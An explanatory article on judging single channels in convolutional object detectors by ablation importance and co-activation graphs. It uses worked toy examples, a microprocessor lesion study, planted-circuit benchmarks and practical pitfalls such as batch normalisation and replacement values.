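# Ablation importance and co-activation graphs as explanations of single channels in convolutional vision networks

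## Channels, detection accuracy and the two measures

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "dog" or "truck" and a confidence score. Many detectors are convolutional neural networks, stacks of layers in which each layer passes small grids of learned numbers, called filters, over the output of the layer before it. A filter and the map of values it produces make up one channel, and a detector contains hundreds or thousands of channels. Researchers often try to explain a single channel with one of two measures. Ablation importance is the accuracy the network loses when they replace the channel's output with an uninformative value. A co-activation graph shows which channels tend to be active on the same images.

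### How a filter produces an activation map

A filter is a small grid of weights, often three by three, that slides across its input. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it, and the sum of the products becomes one output value. Suppose a three-by-three filter has weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the products sum to 0. Over a patch whose right column is bright (1) and whose other columns are dark (0), the sum is 3, so this filter gives high values along vertical edges with the dark side on the left. Training sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the detector's errors.

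A colour image supplies three input maps (red, green and blue), and a layer deep in the network may receive several hundred. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, a filter has a separate grid of weights for each input map, and the network adds the results, position by position, into a single output map. In their example, three filters read two input maps, using six grids of nine weights to produce three output maps. A layer usually also applies a simple nonlinear function to each value, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero. The resulting grid of values is the activation map.

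In an ordinary convolutional network, each filter in the next layer adds up one term from each of its input channels. Ablating a channel changes only that channel's term in each of these sums.

An activation map also keeps track of position: a high value in its upper left corner means that the pattern occurred in the upper left of the image. The map is often smaller than its input, because filters can move several steps at a time. For an input of width $i$, a filter of width $k$, a step (or stride) of $s$ and a border of $p$ zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

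$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

Moving a 3 × 3 filter in steps of two over a 5 × 5 input padded with one zero on each side produces a 3 × 3 map. Pooling layers shrink maps further by keeping only the maximum or the average of each small window. Maps in deep layers are therefore coarse, and each of their values depends on a large part of the image.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper on groups of related channels, uses "neuron" for a single channel of a convolutional layer. Other papers use "unit", "filter" or "feature map".

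### How a detector turns maps into boxes

Engineers usually divide a detector into a backbone, a neck and a head. The backbone turns the image into activation maps. *MMDetection* (2019), the paper on a widely used software toolbox, describes the neck as refining or rearranging these maps and the head as making the predictions. *YOLOv4* (2020) describes the neck as typically collecting maps from different stages of the backbone, along paths that run both up and down the stack, so that the head receives both fine and coarse maps. Two-stage detectors propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes at every position of the maps.

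The first version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of one-stage detectors, is a convenient example because its output is small. It divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts 30 numbers for each cell (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023, *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*). Ten of these describe two boxes, each with a confidence score, two centre coordinates, a height and a width. The other 20 are scores for the 20 classes in the dataset. Current detectors produce far more candidate boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, in which one of the two heads outputs 8,400 candidates per image, each with four box values and one score per class.

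Many of those candidates surround the same object, and the detector has to remove the duplicates. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, measures the overlap between two boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50 pixels, share 5,000 pixels out of 15,000, which gives an IoU of one third. Non-maximum suppression first discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. It then moves the highest-scoring box to the final list, deletes all remaining boxes whose IoU with it exceeds a second threshold, and repeats these two steps until no boxes remain.

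According to Jocher and colleagues, most convolutional detectors still rely on this procedure. The other head of YOLO26 avoids it because training matches each real object to a single prediction. This head returns at most 300 boxes, which need no further filtering.

A backbone channel affects the final list only through this chain. If ablating it lowers a box's score from 0.81 to 0.78, the list may still contain the same boxes. But a change that small can also reverse the score order of two overlapping boxes, so non-maximum suppression keeps a different one.

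### How accuracy becomes one number

To score a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. A predicted box counts as a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and its IoU with a real box reaches a set threshold, often 0.5. A box that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and so is a second box on an object that already has a match. A real object without any matching box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

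$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold admits more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. To avoid picking one threshold, evaluators rank all the boxes of a class by score, add them one at a time from the top, and compute both ratios at each step. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes this procedure for COCO, a standard benchmark with 80 classes.

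Take a test set that contains four dogs and a detector that returns five "dog" boxes:

| Rank by score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after a smoothing step that removes the dips. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) gives the standard form:

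$$AP = \int_0^1 p_{\text{interp}}(r)\,dr, \qquad p_{\text{interp}}(r) = \max_{\tilde r \ge r} p(\tilde r).$$

At each recall level $r$, the smoothed curve takes the detector's best precision at recall $r$ or higher. In the example, this precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.25, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that, because the detector never finds the fourth dog. The area under the curve is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.625.

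Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all classes. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark samples the curve at 11 recall levels and uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. With 11 sample points, the dog example scores 0.614. COCO samples the curve at 101 recall levels and also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Terven and Cordova-Esparza warn that these differences make it hard to compare detectors across the two datasets. They also note that COCO uses "AP" for the mean over classes, so a paper's "AP" may be what others call mAP.

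AP depends on the ranking of the boxes, not the size of their scores. If every score for "dog" falls by a tenth and the same boxes are kept in the same order, AP does not change. AP also does not show where to set the confidence threshold in use, a limitation that *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out.

A yes/no detector labels a whole image, for example by whether a scan shows a tumour or a photograph shows signs of forgery. Because it has no boxes to match, researchers score it by accuracy (the share of images it labels correctly) or by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies.

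### Ablation importance

Let $A(f)$ be the accuracy of network $f$ on a fixed test set, and let $f_{-c}$ be the same network with channel $c$ ablated. The ablation importance of the channel is

$$I_c = A(f) - A(f_{-c}).$$

For a detector, $A$ is usually mAP or the AP of one class. The experimenter replaces the channel's activation map with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its map from another image. They then run the whole test set again with the same trained weights and calculate the change in $A$.

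Suppose that ablating a channel makes the detector miss the third dog it had found, at rank 4 in the table. The other boxes keep their order, and the AP for dogs falls from 0.625 to 0.417, so the channel's importance for that class is 0.208. If the detector has 80 classes and the other 79 are unaffected, mAP falls by only 0.0026. A channel can therefore matter a great deal for one class but barely affect mAP. Importance is negative when the detector scores better without the channel.

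Computation grows with the number of channels because each channel requires its own run through the test set. A network with 1,000 channels and a test set of 5,000 images needs about five million passes. Single-channel ablation also doesn't test the effect of removing channels together. If two channels carry the same information, removing either one does little harm to the network's performance, so both may score near zero even though removing both would do much more harm.

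### Co-activation

The other measure leaves the network intact. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) feed a set of images through a trained network and record one number per channel per image. Each channel outputs a whole map, so the number they record is the average of the map's values (average pooling). The co-activation of two channels is the correlation between their numbers across the images.

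Write $a_i(x)$ for the pooled activation of channel $i$ on image $x$, and $\bar a_i$ for its mean over the dataset. With the Pearson correlation, the co-activation of channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\sum_x \big(a_i(x)-\bar a_i\big)\big(a_j(x)-\bar a_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_x \big(a_i(x)-\bar a_i\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x \big(a_j(x)-\bar a_j\big)^2}}.$$

The value runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the two channels tend to be above their averages on the same images, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Pearson correlation reaches 1 only if the points lie on a straight rising line. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever the two channels put the images in the same order. For example, if one channel gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images and another gives 1, 2, 3 and 10, the Pearson correlation is about 0.89 and the Spearman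 correlation is 1.

Horta and colleagues chose Spearman because they did not expect the relations between channels to be linear. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* uses Spearman for the same reason, but squares the result, so positive and negative associations are treated alike. It also reduces each map to one number by summing absolute values instead of averaging. Pearson is still used, for example in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), which builds correlation graphs for transformers.

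Pooling discards position, as Horta and colleagues acknowledge. A map with one 100 and 99 zeros has the same average as a map of 100 ones, although the first marks a small object and the second shows a faint response everywhere. Two channels can also have high co-activation even if they respond to opposite corners of every image.

One pass through the dataset provides the data for every pair of channels, and the calculation needs no labels. A network with 1,000 channels has 499,500 pairs. To summarize them, researchers build a graph with channels as nodes and correlations as edge weights. They usually drop the weak edges, then look for well-connected nodes (centrality) or tightly connected groups (communities). The graph can also include output classes. In the image classifiers Horta and colleagues studied, an edge could join a hidden channel to a class such as "cat".

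### Three questions about a channel

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, use two terms from neuroscience to distinguish a unit's sensitivity to the input, its receptive field, from its effect on the output, its projective field. Activations show only the receptive field. A channel can be highly active on pictures of wheels while later layers use that activity to lower the score for "boat", or give it weights so close to zero that it has almost no effect.

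Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) observe in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that some units, particularly in the middle layers of a network, have receptive fields with no meaningful description in words. A channel like this still responds to something definite, and its output may still matter.

Ablation importance answers only part of the downstream question, namely how much accuracy depends on the channel. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance, which an intervention such as ablation can establish, from causal role, the operation that the component performs. The same drop in mAP can fit several roles. The channel might raise the scores of real trucks, suppress false boxes on buses, or help place box edges accurately enough to pass the stricter IoU thresholds. Ablation importance is also an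 average over a dataset, so it can be near zero for a channel that helps on some images and hurts on others.

Co-activation helps explain what makes a channel respond only by comparing it with other channels. A strong edge means that two channels respond to the same images, which is informative if someone already knows what one of them responds to. The edge does not show why they respond together. One channel may feed the other, both may respond to the same object, or two different things may often appear together in the photographs. In a dataset where cows usually stand on grass, a channel for cows and a channel for grass will correlate even if neither affects the other. Ablating one channel and measuring the other can test whether the first affects the second.

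Neither formula includes a human concept, so neither measure can be used to determine whether a channel corresponds to one. That requires separate evidence, such as a comparison between the places where the channel is active and image regions that people have labelled "wheel", "fur" or "sky".

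## Testing both measures on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can check an importance score or a co-activation graph against the design of a system that people designed. They can't do this for a trained detector, because nobody knows in advance what each of its channels does.

### A detector with four channels

Consider a yes/no detector with four channels. Half of its test images contain the target ($y = 1$) and half do not ($y = 0$). Channels A, B and C each output $y$, and channel D outputs 1 on every image. The detector computes the score

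$$s = A + B + 0 \cdot C + 3 \cdot D$$

and answers "yes" when $s$ is 3.75 or more. Images with the target score 5 and images without it score 3, so every answer is correct.

A and B each detect the target, and either one is enough. C also detects it but has a weight of zero. D only adds a constant, so a designer could delete it, lower the threshold to 0.75 and get the same answers.

Ablating the channels gives these accuracies:

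| Ablated | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Setting A to zero lowers the score of a target image from 5 to 4, which is still above the threshold. Setting D to zero lowers the score to 2, so the detector classifies every image as lacking the target and is right half the time. The mean of D is 1, its usual value, so mean ablation of D changes nothing. The mean of A is 0.5, so mean ablation of A gives images with the target a score of 4.5 and images without it a score of 3.5, still on opposite sides of the threshold. With resample ablation, A takes its value from a randomly chosen image. Half of the images without the target then receive a 1 and score 4, so they are false alarms and a quarter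 of all images are misclassified.

In the co-activation graph, A, B and C form a triangle because their outputs are identical, giving each pair a correlation of 1. D's output never varies, so its standard deviation is zero, its correlations are undefined, and it has no edges. Adding the output score as a node, as Horta and colleagues did with classes, would not help, because the score equals $2y + 3$ and correlates perfectly with A, B and C.

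This graph does not distinguish C, which the detector ignores, from A and B, which it uses. The difference is in the weights that come after the channels.

Zero ablation makes different errors. It gives A and B an importance of 0, the same as C, although the detector fails when both are removed. It also ranks D first, with 50 points, although D's output carries no information about the image. The 50 points correctly measure the effect of setting D's output to zero, but they are a poor guide to what D detects. Mean ablation removes D from the top of the ranking but still misses A and B. Only resample ablation finds them when channels are ablated one at a time. The next section covers the reasons for choosing a replacement value.

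Using both measures together can't distinguish A, B and C either, because under zero or mean ablation all three have the same importance and the same edges.

### Ablating channels together

The table does contain the missing information, in the row for A and B together. Write $\text{drop}(A)$ for the accuracy lost by ablating A, and $\text{drop}(A,B)$ for the accuracy lost by ablating both. The interaction between them is

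$$\text{drop}(A,B) - \text{drop}(A) - \text{drop}(B).$$

With zero ablation, the interaction is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 points. For A and C it is 0, because removing both leaves the accuracy at 100%. The interaction is positive when removing both channels lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the two single losses, as happens when each channel can substitute for the other. It is negative when the joint loss is smaller than that sum, which happens when both channels are necessary for the same step or when the second ablation undoes the damage from the first.

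The interaction also depends on the replacement value. Resample ablation gives an interaction of 50 − 25 − 25 = 0 for A and B, because the losses from ablating each channel alone add up to the loss from ablating both. An interaction of zero therefore doesn't prove that two channels have unrelated functions.

Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that resembles the case of A and B. Neurons in a motor region on both sides of the brain maintain the plan for a movement during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Silencing one side alone could not have shown that each side can restore the other.

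Ablating pairs of channels is not always enough. If C also had a weight of 1, the detector would still work without any two of A, B and C, so every single-channel drop and every pairwise interaction among them would be zero. Only ablating all three would reduce accuracy.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the members of a group, covers groups of every size. Start with every channel ablated, restore them one at a time in some order, and credit each channel with the accuracy gained when it returns. The channel's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) writes it as

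$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}},$$

where $N$ is the set of all channels and $V(S)$ is the accuracy when only the channels in $S$ are intact. A channel that adds nothing to any group scores zero, and two channels that add the same amount to every group score the same.

In the four-channel detector with zero ablation, accuracy rises from 50% to 100% once D and at least one of A and B are restored. D completes that set in two thirds of the possible restoration orders, and A and B in a sixth each. Dividing the 50-point gain in those proportions gives 33.3 points for D, 8.3 each for A and B, and 0 for C. With mean ablation, the values are 25 points each for A and B, and 0 for C and D, which matches the design. Testing groups of channels therefore separates A and B from C, but it doesn't remove the effect of a bad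 replacement value, since D still ranks first with zero ablation.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses an even smaller example, a network that computes $d = a + b - a \times b$. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and changing just one input to 0 leaves it at 1. The paper compares ways of scoring the paths from the inputs to the output. The score from patching one path in the otherwise intact network differs from the Shapley value, whereas the paper's own score, which accumulates gradients along each path, matches it.

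The main obstacle to computing Shapley values exactly is the number of groups. Four channels form 16 groups, but 1,000 channels form about 10³⁰¹, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of channel orderings.

### Every transistor of a microprocessor

The four-channel detector shows that the measures can fail, but it was designed to make them fail. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried similar methods on a real microprocessor, the MOS 6502. Engineers know its design at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form circuits such as one-bit adders, and circuits form larger units such as the arithmetic unit and the registers, which hold numbers during a calculation.

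An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 main transistors and their wiring in a simulator. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They could record every transistor without noise and repeat any experiment, as researchers can with a convolutional network but not with a brain.

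For the lesion study they forced one transistor at a time to stay "on" and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. They found that:

- 1,560 transistors stopped all three games
- 200 stopped two of them
- 186 stopped only one
- 1,565 had no effect (the four counts add up to one more than the total of 3,510)

None of the 186 transistors is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit such as an adder, and a game fails if it needs that circuit while starting up. Someone who did not know the design might label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", a finding that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". A different set of games could produce a different list of transistors.

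The replacement value matters here too. Forcing a transistor "on" changes nothing if it is already on whenever the game needs it, just as mean ablation of D changes nothing. Some of the 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect could therefore be necessary parts that were usually on anyway.

For the correlation analysis, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", the term for a nerve cell firing. They recorded 64 transistors with close to average activity during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were correlated very weakly or not at all, but the transistors were still coordinated as a group. Jonas and Kording showed this by shuffling the data to see how often many transistors would switch together if they were independent. The distribution from the real chip was clearly different.

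If Jonas and Kording had turned these correlations into a graph and kept only the strong edges, the graph would have been almost empty for these 64 transistors and would have suggested the wrong conclusion. Correlations failed in the opposite direction in the four-channel detector, where the unused channel C had perfect edges.

Jonas and Kording also plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors were strongly related to brightness, including five shown in the paper. They knew from the design that none of the five had a direct role in setting that brightness, and they suspected that the relation came from differences between stages of the game. A researcher who didn't know the design could easily have named them "brightness transistors".

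Some of the other analyses did find real parts of the chip. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six combined signals, some followed the chip's clock and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. They considered this a limited success, because these signals don't explain how the chip processes an instruction.

Lesions and correlations did not reveal the chip's design partly because both were applied to single transistors and pairs of transistors, while the design is a hierarchy of modules. The behaviours were also too broad, since starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once and a failure doesn't show which one was lost. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated one arithmetic operation at every step. mAP is a similarly broad measure of a detector's behaviour.

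Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes an earlier, related thought experiment about larger parts. A researcher collects hammer-damaged computers and finds that those with faulty video all have damaged video cards. She now knows that the video card is necessary for video, but not how it produces a picture.

### Is a trained network like a microprocessor?

When Jonas and Kording released their results in 2016, some neuroscientists rejected the comparison with brains. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute argued in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) that brains respond differently to the same situation, while computers are built to repeat themselves, and that brains have many backup circuits. He added that a microprocessor can run any program, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", and that people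 designed the chip while evolution shaped the brain.

Only some of this applies to a convolutional detector. With fixed weights, it normally gives the same output each time it sees the same image. But training, not an engineer, sets those weights, and the detector runs no separate program. The lack of a separate program weakens the analogy considerably. A transistor cannot be specialised for Donkey Kong because the game is in the software, but training could produce a channel that serves only the class "dog". The 186 transistors therefore show that when ablating a channel harms only one class, that result alone cannot establish whether the channel is specialised for that class.

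Because backup circuits can mask the removal of a single part, single ablation will miss more in a network with many duplicate channels than in a chip where 44% of transistors are individually essential.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge most of the differences between brains and processors, and advise caution about generalising between them. But they argue that the methods had an easier task on the chip, which has only one type of transistor, no random variation and far fewer parts than a brain. This is a good argument against the idea that more data alone would solve the problem. It is a weaker basis for predicting how the methods would perform on trained networks, since a method could fail on a chip for reasons that don't apply to a network.

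In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion about data without using the analogy. A network's weights and activation functions already account for every output, so in a sense all its low-level causal facts are known. People lack a simpler description that is still true of the network. A complete list of single-channel ablations adds low-level facts but does not provide that description.

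Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained networks as a better test bed than a processor because they share more properties with brains. Nobody knows the right answer for these networks in advance, which is a drawback, but Lindsay argues that it is also partly an advantage because analysts who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing. She suggests testing a method by using it to form a hypothesis about the network, then running a new experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong. In the four-channel detector, someone who suspected from the graph that A and B were interchangeable could predict that ablating both would do much more harm than ablating either alone, but the same prediction for A and C would fail.

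Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up the processor study with a small network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm developed both the network's connections and their weights, so they did not plant a mechanism in it. The network reached an average score of 337, compared with 148 for random play. They then lesioned its neurons and connections, first one at a time and later in combinations.

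Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had almost no effect, but removing only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. A lesion can therefore do less harm than a smaller lesion it includes, so a near-zero score for a neuron does not mean that its connections are unimportant. When Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 sampled orders, neuron 0 ranked first. They also found a few pairs of lesions in which the second restored performance that the first had disrupted, which is the negative interaction described above.

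This network shows that single lesions can give contradictory results even when nobody designed the network to produce them. However, it is not convolutional, and it has no known design against which to check the Shapley ranking.

### Networks with planted mechanisms

Researchers can test methods on a trained network and still know the right answer by building a known mechanism into it. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, began with a single artificial neuron that received 30 sine waves. One version of the neuron added the waves, another doubled their sum, and a third passed the sum through a curved function that compresses values into the range from −1 to 1. The team used Shapley values to calculate how much each wave contributed to the output at each moment.

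The contributions were identical to the waves with simple addition and twice as large with doubling. They had a different shape with the curved function, because it acted on the sum, so the effect of each wave depended on the other 29. The input waves were the same in all three versions, so a co-activation graph of the inputs would also be the same, even though their contributions differed.

In the same paper, Fakhar and colleagues examined a small recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back into each other) that predicts a chaotic signal. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, but it contributed a lot to the output. Ranking neurons by activity would have put it near the bottom.

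Larger planted tests use transformers, the type of network behind language models. Researchers can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, but *InterpBench* (2024) argues that such networks are too unlike trained ones to be a fair test. It instead trains models to follow a chosen circuit (a specified set of components and connections) while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary transformers.

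In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these models to test the ablation score that researchers commonly use to evaluate circuits. To compute the score, they kept the proposed circuit, replaced every signal from outside it, and measured how close the output stayed to the intact model's. They made wrong circuits of the same size by replacing some of the true circuit's components, from just one up to three quarters of them, with components from outside it. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new inputs. They counted an error when the circuit with the better ablation score was the one that matched fewer answers.

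| Replacement value | Errors between two altered circuits, lowest to highest of ten models |
|---|---|
| Values from another input (resample) | 0.7% to 16.3% |
| Mean | 1.1% to 21.6% |
| Zero | 8.4% to 70.2% |

The errors were often large. In one model, zero replacement ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons that included the true circuit, and that worse circuit matched the intact model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the better one. Mean replacement made no errors in those comparisons.

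The table may favour resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling when they counted matching answers. Zero isn't always the worst replacement. In a language model whose circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand, comparisons with that circuit were wrong 33.9% of the time with the mean and 3.9% with zero. These tests replaced large parts of transformers, so the error rates don't apply to removing one channel from a convolutional detector.

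Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the altered conditions in which the remaining components work. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected errors disappeared. The four-channel detector has the same weakness. It uses only A and B to recognise the target, but setting C and D to zero lowers its accuracy to 50%, while setting them to their means keeps it at 100%.

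## How a channel is removed, and what distorts the result

The experimenter has more choices to make with a trained network than with the four-channel detector, and each can change a channel's score. Besides choosing a replacement value, they have to decide exactly where to insert it, whether to retrain the network afterwards, and how many channels to remove at once.

### The procedure and its cost

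To score a channel, the experimenter replaces its map at a chosen point in the network, such as directly after a layer's ReLU, and measures the drop in accuracy. They then restore the channel and move on to the next one.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) separately removed each of the 4,224 channels of VGG-16, an image classifier they had adapted to recognise 200 species of birds. They wanted to prune the network, which means permanently deleting channels to make it faster. They recorded the change in loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rather than the change in accuracy. Testing every channel on 6,000 images, about the size of their training set, takes 25 million passes through the network.

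The median importance tended to fall with depth, but every layer had some channels that ranked high in the whole network and others that ranked low. Skipping the deep layers to save time would therefore miss some important channels. An experimenter can instead save time by storing the outputs of the layers before the ablated channel, which the ablation doesn't affect, and rerunning only the layers after it.

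### Estimating the effect from gradients

A much cheaper method uses gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the rate at which the loss changes when that activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network provides the gradients for every channel at once. If $a_p$ is the channel's activation at position $p$ and $a'_p$ is the replacement, the estimated change in the loss $L$ is

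$$\Delta L \approx \sum_p (a'_p - a_p)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_p}.$$

For zero ablation, the linear estimate of the change in output is minus the sum of activation times gradient. This assumes the slope stays constant as the activation goes to zero, so the estimate fails when the slope changes. Suppose a channel outputs 3 and the later layers compute $\min(1, a)$. The slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is no change, but removing the channel lowers the result from 1 to 0. If the later layers compute $\max(0, a - 1)$ instead, the estimated fall is 3 and the true fall is 2.

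In the VGG-16 bird classifier, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and the true ranking was 0.95 in the first layer but only 0.54 in the eighth, and it averaged 0.73 over the 13 layers. For AlexNet, an older classifier trained on ImageNet, the correlation within layers was 0.58. Raw scores from different layers were not comparable. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked all the VGG-16 channels together, the correlation was 0.14, and it rose to 0.73 after they rescaled the scores within each layer.

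Their score also differs from ablation importance because it takes the absolute value for each image before averaging. A channel that lowers the loss by 1 on half of the images and raises it by 1 on the other half therefore scores 1, although its average effect is zero. No gradient method can estimate a drop in mAP directly, because mAP changes in jumps when boxes change places in the ranking or cross a threshold. A gradient can only estimate the change in a smooth quantity such as the loss or the score of one box.

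Research on language models, where the method is called attribution patching, has examined the errors more closely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between components. It found an $R^2$ of only 0.27, and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The paper still recommends the method for finding circuits.

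*AtP* (2024) traced many missed components to saturation, where the curve is flat, as in the $\min(1, a)$ example. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to curvature, which one further gradient-like calculation can estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2, a small language model. A reasonable compromise is to shortlist channels by gradient, then ablate the shortlist and a random sample of low-scoring channels to see what the estimate misses.

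### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales every channel separately. If $x$ is the convolution's output, the result is

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, which the network estimates during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers. An obvious way to remove a channel is to set its filter's weights and bias to zero. This makes $x$ zero, but the channel then outputs the constant

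$$y = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}.$$

A channel with $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\mu = -2$ and $\sigma = 1$ normally has outputs that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. After the removal, it outputs 2.5 at every position of every image, which is two standard deviations above its average. If $\mu$ were 2 instead, the constant would be −1.5, which a following ReLU turns into zero. Whether the procedure turns a channel off therefore depends on these four values.

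The experimenter can get a true zero by setting the map to zero after batch normalisation, or by setting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero. Software often merges batch normalisation into the convolution to save time, and zeroing the merged weights and bias also gives a true zero. Two researchers who both report that they "zeroed the filter" may therefore have made different interventions.

The point of intervention also affects gradient estimates of importance. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) multiplied each channel by a gate with the value 1 and estimated the channel's importance from the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate. They tested this on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. For the first convolution in each block, the estimates' rank correlation with the actual effects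 of removal was 0.955 when the gate came after batch normalisation and 0.275 when it came before.

A likely reason is that, during training, batch normalisation recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each batch of images. Multiplying its whole input by a constant then barely changes its output, so the gate's gradient over the batch is close to zero. Gradients for individual images can still be nonzero, and when the team used those, the correlation for gates before batch normalisation rose to 0.642.

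With gates after batch normalisation, the method achieved rank correlations of 0.932 to 0.999 across all layers on three larger ImageNet classifiers, and average correlations within layers of 0.849 to 0.974. So gradient estimates can be good in convolutional classifiers, at least for changes in loss under zero ablation.

Batch normalisation also makes it unreliable to judge a channel by the size of its filter's weights, a shortcut that takes even less computation. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) explains that the size of a normalised map depends on $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Doubling a filter's weights and bias also doubles $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the output stays the same.

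During the ablation run, the network should use its stored values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If the software recalculates them from the ablated network's activations, later layers rescale their inputs, which may hide part of the damage.

### Residual blocks

A residual block adds its input to the output of its own convolutions:

$$y = x + F(x).$$

The shortcut is the direct path for $x$. Suppose that at some position the shortcut carries 2 and the block's last filter adds 0.5. Zeroing the filter's output lowers the sum from 2.5 to 2, so most of the signal remains. If the filter adds −2 instead, zeroing its output raises the sum from 0 to 2. Removing a filter can therefore restore a signal that the filter was cancelling.

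The experimenter can instead replace the map after the addition, which also removes the shortcut's signal. But by then the map includes what earlier blocks have added, and later blocks may add to the same position in the stack. Replacing it therefore measures how much the network depends on everything the map has accumulated so far, whereas replacing the map before the addition measures what one filter contributes. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues scored both kinds of map in a 101-layer residual network, and the gradient estimates still had a rank correlation of 0.946 with real removal.

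### The replacement value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the image that the later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, either by making the image look like a different one or by creating a combination of activations that never occurred in training. If the replacement gives a water channel a high value on a photograph of a street, the detector may add a false "boat" box. The inserted value causes that error, and the channel may have contributed nothing to the original prediction.

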